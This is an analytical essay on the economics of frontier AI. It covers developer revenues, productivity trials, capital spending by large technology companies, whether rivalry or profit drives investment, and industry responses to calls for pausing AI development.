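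But the theory predicts that developers will invest too little. If an improvement costs $3 billion and creates $5 billion of value, a developer that captures only half of that value won't make it. Users also invest too little, because they ignore how their applications benefit the developer and, through better technology, other industries. So even if AI is enormously valuable, its returns could give developers too little reason to improve it. If developers are spending more than their returns justify, rivalry or a bet on AGI would be a more likely explanation.

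### Why the gains arrive late

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David described the best-known delay. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

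Official statistics can make the delay look worse. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson pointed out that companies adopting a new technology spend heavily on retraining and reorganisation, which statisticians mostly don't count as output. If a firm with 100 workers moves five of them from production to redesigning the business, its measured output per worker falls by about 5%, although the five are building something useful. When the redesign later raises output, measured productivity jumps.

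Some applications never repay the cost of setting them up. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, an account of a workshop for economists, gives the example of a bank that wants to replace its customer service staff with a chatbot. The bank first has to adapt a model to its private data. If few customers use the chatbot, the bank may lose money even though AI handles each conversation more cheaply than a person.

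Weak early figures are therefore to be expected whether a general-purpose technology eventually succeeds or fails. A theory that allows for forty years of delay can be used to excuse almost any disappointment, so it matters what buyers and users of AI gain now.

### What developers earn

Buyers are spending more. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). The latest quarterly figures are in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

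| 2026 | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

The adjusted margins leave out some costs, such as pay in shares, and the two companies may leave out different ones. The companies also count revenue differently, which partly explains Anthropic's lead in revenue. When a customer buys $1 of AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar, while OpenAI counts only its cut of some such sales, about 20 cents in Patience's example.

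Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reported that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year on revenue of $33.2 billion. But $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment tied to its financing, unrelated to whether its models are profitable. Sacra, which researches private companies, put the operating loss for the same period at $1.26 billion.

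Anthropic's sales therefore nearly cover its running costs, including research, which is good evidence that a developer can work at the frontier without depending on hopes of AGI. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the company has committed to far larger computing bills. OpenAI is far from covering its costs. On the adjusted figures, it spends about $2.09 for every dollar it takes in, and its quarterly loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion even as its margin improved.

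Customers' spending is better evidence of what AI short of general intelligence is worth than investors' spending. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but some of the investors may have been betting on AGI. A company that pays to have its contracts summarised gets no share of the profits from AGI if it arrives.

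These customers can also leave quickly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, not subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Sacra estimated that Anthropic's largest customers, numbering about 11,900, provide 74% of its revenue, or about $2.2 million each over twelve months. But customers don't always intend to spend so much. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* repeated a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's model Claude in one month.

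### What users gain

Randomised trials compare similar people with and without AI, so they can measure its effect better than sales can. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Programmers who used an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 46%. The early assistant they used mostly suggested the next lines of code.

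*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports a six-month trial that gave a random selection of 7,137 workers at 66 firms an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks the workers did. This is much like putting an electric motor where the steam engine used to be, since the firms gave the tool to individuals without reorganising work around it.

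Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether each task allowed AI (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Surprisingly, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason not to rely on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

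METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, and that interval also included zero. METR thought the trial probably understated the benefit, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

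Most trials compare AI with no AI, so they can't show whether a better model is worth more than the last one. METR's pair of trials comes closer. The apparent change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up is consistent with each improvement adding value, but the samples were small, and the programmers had also had time to learn the tools.

Companies as a whole report smaller benefits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported cost savings of less than 10%. Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive", Axios reported. That conclusion seems harsher than the figure warrants, because a company would usually be very pleased to cut its costs by 8%, unless it had spent most of the savings on AI.

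US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). This was at the low end of the range for the past two years and about the average since 1947. A real gain from AI could easily go unnoticed in such a figure. If workers became 20% more productive over two years in a tenth of all working hours, total output per hour would grow by an extra 1% a year.

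The trials and the surveys measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that different measures of companies' AI use can lead to different conclusions. A programmer may finish more tasks without the company selling more software, and a company that saves money may have to pass the savings on to its customers. The customers then benefit, but the company has less reason to pay for AI. If most buyers still see no effect on profit in a few years, developers' revenue will be much less secure than its growth suggests.

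### Scientific returns

AlphaFold is probably the clearest example of a very valuable AI system that is not general. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

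AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably lie close together in the folded protein. A neural network trained on known structures combines these clues and outputs a position for each atom and an estimate of how reliable each part is. In a blind test against other methods, its typical error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. Jumper, Evans and colleagues reported these results in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

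DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Scientists had determined about 200,000 in several decades of laboratory work. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the project, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the predictions. A predicted structure is only an early step towards a medicine, but it lets a biologist start work that might otherwise have waited years.

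AlphaFold 2 supports the view that specialised systems could deliver many of the benefits people hope for from AGI, but it is a poor argument for larger general models. It only predicts protein structures, and it trained for about eleven days on 128 of Google's processor cores, a tiny amount of computing by the standards of today's frontier models. DeepMind gave the predictions away, so most of their value went to other people. Scientific value on this scale may attract researchers, governments and good publicity, but it won't necessarily pay for the next system.

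*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published by Alman and Vassilevska Williams in October 2026, refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. One concerns the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The well-known methods take about n² steps, and researchers had long assumed that no method could do substantially better. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.

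For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps, and the method's overhead would probably cancel out that saving. The result's value is almost entirely intellectual. Researchers had argued from the two assumptions that many other problems had no faster solution, and those arguments no longer hold.

Anthropic can't charge for a theorem, but it sells general-purpose models, so it can use the same kind of system for customers' code and for mathematics. Once customers have paid for the model, using it for science costs relatively little extra. Such discoveries are therefore better seen as a by-product of commercial development than as a reason for it, except for researchers who would gladly do the work for its own sake.

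### Would it be enough to deploy existing models?

All this value might be a reason to use existing AI more widely rather than build stronger AI. *AI is Racing Forward*, a Second Thoughts blog post written when OpenAI's first reasoning model was new, guessed that if developers stopped improving their models, people would still need a decade to find all the uses for the ones they had. Models have improved a great deal since then, but people still haven't found all their uses. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, described the applications that turn models into usable products as still "in their infancy, except for a few industries".

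The objection is strong for the economy as a whole. The usual reply is that a single developer can't rely on income from its existing models, however many uses for them remain undiscovered, because customers will switch to a rival's better or cheaper model.

Falling prices support this reply. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an earlier paper from the same project, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied business use of language models on Microsoft's cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between hundreds of models. They found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 on benchmarks had fallen about a thousandfold. If that took two years at a steady rate, the price fell by about 97% a year. A developer that made no advances for a year would then compete with rivals charging about 3% of its original price for the same ability.

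That overstates the loss of profit, since costs have fallen too. Better training methods and hardware let companies provide the same ability with less computing. A developer could, in principle, keep cutting its costs without making its models more capable. It would still have to compete with open models, which anyone with enough hardware can run. Demirer and colleagues found that these were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar scores.

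### Better or merely cheaper?

Customers paid roughly the same per unit of use throughout 2025, even as prices collapsed, because they moved to better models as these became affordable. Had they been content with the previous year's abilities, they would have paid far less. The models' median score on an intelligence index, weighted by use, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 in December, according to the 2026 article quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. This is probably the best evidence that customers will pay for improvement. However, the mix of customers may have changed over the year, and OpenRouter attracts a disproportionate number of startups and programmers.

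Customers also adopt good new models quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used data from early 2025 and found that demand for improved models levelled off within a few weeks of release. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December had held just 20% of the market four months earlier, and that none of them had existed ten months earlier.

Few of these customers need the most capable models, though. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) cited figures from 70,000 companies in which Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, accounted for only about 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools. Miles Clements, whose firm invested nearly $1 billion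 in Anthropic, said that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier". Fable 5 was expensive, and the White House had forced Anthropic to withdraw it for a time, so the figure may understate demand for a cheaper model of the same quality.

Customers may also leave one developer for another less often than the reply implies. According to MIT FutureTech, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 took users mainly from Sonnet 3.5 and hardly any from rivals. Use of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly without displacing much use of other models. Many users stayed with old models even where switching was easy, perhaps because testing a replacement takes time. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models on Microsoft's cloud gave more than 90% of their use to one.

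Even so, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The leader can change like this if existing customers mostly stay and new ones choose whichever model is best at the time. In a fast-growing market, a developer that stopped advancing its models would lose market share long before it lost revenue. It could keep earning money from its existing models for some time, but probably not for the decade it might take to find every use for them.

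The switch to cheaper models became more obvious in 2026. In mid-2025, closed models handled about 80% of the text processed through OpenRouter. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers handled only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two shares aren't strictly comparable because the second covers fewer companies, and those companies' total use was still growing. But a fall this large is hard to explain unless many buyers found cheaper models good enough.

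Developers have made AI cheaper to use. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan. The company told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Dina noted that OpenAI's recent growth followed new models, steep price cuts and a push into AI agents, which makes it impossible to say how much came from better models alone.

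Price cuts may not increase revenue much. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a company hosting a model cuts its price by 1%, use rises by slightly more than 1%. If the rise is 1.1%, a 10% price cut increases revenue by only about 1%, while the host has to process 12% more text. The estimate is preliminary and covers only the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that many users will pay extra for quality. Developers therefore have a reason to compete on ability as well as price.

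A stronger model can lower costs too, because it may need fewer attempts at a task. Developers can also train a small, cheap model to imitate a large one, so the large one may be worth building even if few customers buy it directly. Rivals may be able to copy the large model the same way, which would reduce its developer's return.

The reply works best for a developer that stops while its rivals continue. If all of them stopped, customers would have nothing better to switch to. Existing models would hold their value for much longer, though companies hosting open models would still undercut the closed ones. Much of the commercial case for building stronger models, instead of just deploying existing ones, therefore depends on rivals building them too. Programming is the main exception, because its users keep paying for models near the frontier.

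## How much companies spend and the reasons they give

If the case for building stronger models depends on rivals building them too, companies should change their plans when a rival acts. Google's response to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, was the first clear example. Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but hadn't released it to the public. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December that the company had to be more careful than a startup because errors would do more damage to its reputation.

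Later that month, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had moved several teams to AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a search engine that used an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". In April, Google merged its two AI laboratories.

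Google was protecting its search business, and a company can do that without believing in AGI. But ChatGPT also showed that tens of millions of people wanted a chatbot, so Google may have been reacting to a new market as well as a rival.

Google changed its products and staffing before it sharply increased its capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Capital expenditure at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose only from about $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023, then to $52.5 billion in 2024.

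### The risk of being late

By July 2024, investors were asking whether this spending made sense. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", NBC DFW reported. He added that Alphabet could use the infrastructure even if it built too much. In the same week, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg said there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding. He still called their decisions rational, saying that a company that fell behind would be badly placed in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

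David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, took both remarks as support for his view that game theory and the fear of missing out drive the spending more than revenue does. His view fits Zuckerberg's remark better than Pichai's. A cloud company that underinvests also has to turn away paying customers, so it would have a reason to build even without rivals.

In September 2025, Zuckerberg said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that preparing too slowly was the greater risk (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). He gave the example of a company that plans for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three.

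### The break-even probability

Suppose Meta risks $200 billion to avoid losing $2,000 billion by being late. The first figure is roughly Zuckerberg's, and the second is invented. Let p be the chance that building slowly would cause the loss, and assume that building fast would prevent it. Building fast makes sense if p × $2,000 billion is more than $200 billion, so p has to be above 10%. The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions:

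| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| As above | 10% |
| Being late costs only $500 billion | 40% |
| Being late costs $10,000 billion | 2% |
| Building fast prevents the loss only half the time | 20% |
| Half of the $200 billion keeps its value whatever happens | 5% |

In Zuckerberg's example, p is the chance that superintelligence comes early and that latecomers can't recover, not the chance that somebody will eventually build it. If there is a 20% chance that it comes early, and a 25% chance that a late company then loses $2 trillion, p is only 5% and the bet isn't worth making.

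A loss of $2 trillion is slightly more than Meta's entire stock-market value in September 2025, so the company would have to lose everything or miss a gain of about that size. A missed gain is the more natural reading, because Lazarus reported that Zuckerberg didn't think Meta's survival depended on AI.

This is a bet on AGI or superintelligence. Investors who instead want a return on each step can work out the income they need without estimating the chance of superintelligence. If $200 billion of data centres lasted six years, an investor who discounts future income at 8% a year would want them to bring in about $43 billion a year after running costs.

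The two motives can also combine. If the data centres brought in only $30 billion a year, they would be worth about $139 billion, which is $61 billion less than they cost. A 3.1% chance of avoiding the $2,000 billion loss would make up the difference. A company with good sales can therefore justify spending more than those sales support, even if it thinks superintelligence is unlikely. If it stopped believing in superintelligence altogether, it would drop its weakest projects but keep the ones that pay for themselves.

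### What the companies spend

Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, and in February 2026 it planned to spend $175–185 billion that year (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*). A week earlier, Meta had announced plans to nearly double its own spending. Three of the four largest spenders then raised their plans further. The last column shows free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure.

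| Company | Earlier plan for 2026 | Plan in October 2026 | Spent in July–September | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | About $200 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion over the quarter |
| Amazon | $200 billion | About $220 billion | $75.9 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | About $170 billion | $45.2 billion | Positive |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion over the quarter |

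The October figures for Alphabet and Meta come from two articles by Gerut (2026), *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* and *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Most of the Microsoft figures come from Herrera's *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026), and the company's earlier plan comes from 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Amazon raised its planned spending from $200 billion in February to $220 billion in July, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). It had spent $128 billion in 2025.

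Amazon expects to spend significantly more again in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Gerut put Alphabet's expected spending for that year at $300 billion but didn't specify whether the forecast was the company's or analysts'. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, promised more details with the next results. The October reports on Microsoft and Meta gave totals only for 2026. Melissa Otto of S&P Global expected the industry's capital expenditure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

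These sums are much larger than the cost of developing more advanced AI models. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites. Ashkenazi said in February that Alphabet's spending supports Google DeepMind's frontier models, but also search, advertising and cloud customers. A company could easily use many new data centres just to run the models it already has.

### From fear of being late to customer demand

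In 2026, executives talked more about customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense* that Pichai cited rising demand for Google's cloud services as evidence that the spending was already producing returns. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, gave the most detailed commercial case. Amazon's cloud business had revenue running at $184 billion a year, and Jassy forecast more than $1 trillion a year within five to ten years, without mentioning AGI. That would take annual growth of about 40% for five years or 18% for ten. The forecast is ambitious but not absurd, since the business grew 39.3% over the past year.

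Jassy also expected six to eight frontier models of similar quality to coexist in two or three years, so he did not expect a single winner. Amazon sells access to many companies' models, so this future would suit it. Yet he called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said Amazon had to invest to stay ahead, so competition was still one of his reasons for investing.

Zuckerberg gave both kinds of reason in the results that Meta (2026) published in October. He described progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone" and said that the company's investments were paying off.

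Most of these remarks were meant for investors, who had become more worried about returns. Executives may have changed the reasons they gave to suit that audience while their motives stayed the same.

The commercial case also depends on what customers believe. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $15 billion more. Amazon can expect an ordinary profit from renting out computers, but Anthropic may be renting them partly as a bet on AGI. If developers lost faith in AGI, some of the demand Jassy counts on could disappear.

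### Did falling share prices change the plans?

AI-related shares fell from October to December 2026, which partly tests whether investor enthusiasm was the main reason for the spending. If it was, companies should have cut their plans when that enthusiasm faded.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after it reported its results on October 28. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, knew this when Amazon reported the next day, but the company kept its $220 billion spending plan. Its shares fell too. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that they would keep spending heavily. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that worries about the spending helped erase $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies.

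Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by about $5 billion. Hood said that late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies had held down spending in the latest quarter, and Microsoft's shares rose after the results, so the lower forecast was probably not a response to investors.

The companies didn't cut their spending plans in October, but they had only a few days to react. The worst day was November 5, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. AI shares fell again on December 4. Large companies usually revise their spending plans when they report quarterly results, and the next reports are due in early 2027, so the October plans can't show how companies responded to the later, larger falls.

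It is also unclear what investors had lost confidence in. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, linked the November fall to the rejection of data centres by voters in the US midterm elections two days earlier. Alphabet's fall in October was partly due to weak growth in search advertising. The analyst Luke Lango said the company's problem was "how do we pay for it", not a lack of demand. None of this implies that investors had come to think AGI was less likely.

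A company could refuse to cut its spending for several reasons. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year and Microsoft's had grown by 48%, so a company interested only in ordinary profit could reasonably keep spending. A company afraid of its rivals would also keep spending as long as they did. The October plans are modest evidence that investors' enthusiasm alone isn't keeping the spending going, but they don't show whether companies are motivated by profit or rivalry.

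### Sunk costs and imitation

Companies may keep spending because of what they have already spent. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and turns out to be worth only $5 billion. Nobody would start it. But once the owner has spent $6 billion, finishing it costs another $4 billion and produces something worth $5 billion, so it is rational to continue. (The sunk cost fallacy is different, because someone who commits it would continue even if the finished building were worth only $3 billion.)

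Contracts have a similar effect. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has promised cloud and computing companies at least $389.9 billion. Both companies would still be bound by these commitments if they lost faith in AGI.

Sunk costs explain why spending falls slowly, but not why companies keep raising their spending plans. Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 plan in July, which was a new decision. Chips go out of date quickly, so companies must decide every few years whether to replace them. 财联社 reported that about 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes on short-lived assets such as chips, compared with half the year before. A company with too many data centres can run existing models on them or rent them out, without training stronger models.

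Imitation could explain why companies' spending plans rise together. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who ignore their own information and copy others to protect their reputations. If everyone makes the same mistake, investors are less likely to blame any one manager for it. Unlike companies in a race, these managers would copy a rival's spending even if it didn't threaten their sales.

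Meta and Alphabet both announced huge spending increases within a week of each other in early 2026. The timing is consistent with imitation, but large companies report their results at about the same time anyway, and they all see the same growth in demand. A company that copied its peers' spending while its own data centres were half empty would be better evidence. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon fits that description, since Microsoft is short of capacity and Jassy says customers take new chips almost as fast as Amazon installs them.

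### Cheap capital and pressure from the stock market

The largest technology companies could long pay for data centres out of their own cash, but that is less true now. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It had already raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June.

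If easy money drives the spending, companies that rely on investors should cut back first when their shares fall. The effect on Alphabet is probably small, because after an 11% fall a company has to issue about 12% more shares to raise the same amount. Meta plans to issue non-voting shares, which would raise money for AI and protect Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Meta had warned that his voting power could fall to about 53% or lower if he had to sell many of his current shares to pay a proposed tax. He could sell the new shares instead and keep his votes, so other shareholders would struggle to force him to cut spending.

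Developers without a profitable older business are more exposed to a loss of funding. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic depended on continued fundraising, which could fail for reasons outside their control. This dependence also makes them compete to raise money first. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the risk that whichever company listed on the stock market first would gain an advantage in getting chips, data centres and staff. Investors still had plenty of money for AI in November, when Anthropic made its record share sale.

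A developer can also be forced to keep improving its models to protect a high valuation. Suppose investors value a company at $1,000 billion because they expect each of its models to beat the last, and would value it at only $600 billion otherwise. The next model costs $50 billion and will earn back $30 billion. The company would lose $20 billion by building it, but skipping it would cut the company's value by $400 billion once investors noticed. Executives who own shares, or who need to sell new ones soon, would build the model even if they didn't believe in AGI themselves, as long as their investors did. Repeated losses would eventually lower investors' expectations too, so this can't go on forever.

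*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) described this pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic as they prepared to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. Mills cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, or $1.4 trillion a year on average. A 10% annual return on $7 trillion would be $700 billion, and the companies would also have to replace worn-out chips. Mills argued that developers have to outpace competitors to profit from such an investment.

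The stock market can also discourage spending. In October, investors sold shares in Alphabet and Amazon partly because both companies were using up so much cash. A listed developer has to publish its costs every quarter, which makes it harder to hide a model that will never pay for itself.

### Separating rivalry from expected profit

Since total spending can't separate rivalry from expected profit, how a company reacts to particular events would be more informative.

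| Event | If expected profit drives spending | If rivalry drives spending |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a better model, but the company's own sales and forecasts don't change | Plans stay about the same | Plans rise |
| The closest rival runs into trouble | Plans stay the same or rise, because its customers become available | Plans ease |
| The next project can't cover its cost | The company drops it | The company may build it to avoid falling behind |
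| Customers want more computing than the company has | It gives capacity to whatever earns the most | It may reserve capacity for training, even at a loss |

Google's response in 2022 resembles the rivalry prediction in the first row, except that ChatGPT's popularity probably did change Google's forecasts. A rival's technical advance that attracted few customers would be a clearer test. The second row could be especially useful because the two explanations predict opposite changes when a competitor suffers a setback.

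Negative free cash flow is weak evidence for the third row. Even a data centre that turns out to be profitable uses up cash while it is being built, and a fast-growing company may always have several under construction. An outsider would need to know what the company expected from its least promising project when it approved the spending.

The last row is the easiest to apply now because computing is scarce. Herrera reported that Microsoft has struggled to balance its partners' needs with those of its own AI models. If a company turns away customers to train a new model, it either expects that model to be worth more than the lost sales or fears what would happen without one. Its internal forecasts could show which, but published accounts rarely give even the split between training and serving customers. Ashkenazi, for example, said that about 60% of Alphabet's capital expenditure went to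 servers and 40% to data centres and networking equipment, but the same server can train a new model or run an old one.

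## What happened when developers were asked to slow down

Developers' reactions to a proposed slowdown might show whether rivalry or expected profit drives them, which their spending plans can't. Only developers trapped in a race should welcome a rule that slows everyone down. In March 2023, campaigners asked the whole industry to pause, and in 2026 several developers called for a slowdown themselves.

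### The six-month pause of 2023

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and wanted governments to impose one if developers didn't act quickly. During the pause, laboratories would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

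The request was fairly narrow. Developers would have given up only the next step in capability for half a year, and could have kept their products and income. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. The letter even encouraged developers to make existing models more accurate and reliable.

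The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The Decoder named Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, among the early signatories. Three researchers at DeepMind also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

No leading developer agreed to pause. AI companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Within the six months of the proposed pause, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Anthropic released Claude 2. Musk launched the AI company xAI despite having signed the letter calling for the pause.

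OpenAI, the letter's most obvious target, is a partial exception. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. If that was true, OpenAI may have met the letter's main condition for a while without agreeing to it.

Altman's stated objection was that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Pichai said he didn't see how a pause could work without governments. Three years later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" at the time because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their risks then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Only Pichai's objection has much to do with rivals.

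The refusals are weak evidence of motive because rivalry, financial returns and a bet on AGI explain them about equally well. The institute couldn't verify or enforce compliance, so a developer willing to stop alongside its rivals had no assurance that they would stop, and would have carried on. A developer that only wanted to sell a better model would have done the same.

### Calls from inside the companies

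Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models had certain capabilities. It weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Anthropic then became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, on June 4. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

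A company that backs away from a promise to stop alone and then asks for a way to stop together with its rivals is behaving as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. But the danger had also grown in the meantime. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.

On July 28, 1,224 employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Willison, a programmer and blogger, reported 1,324 signatures a few days later.

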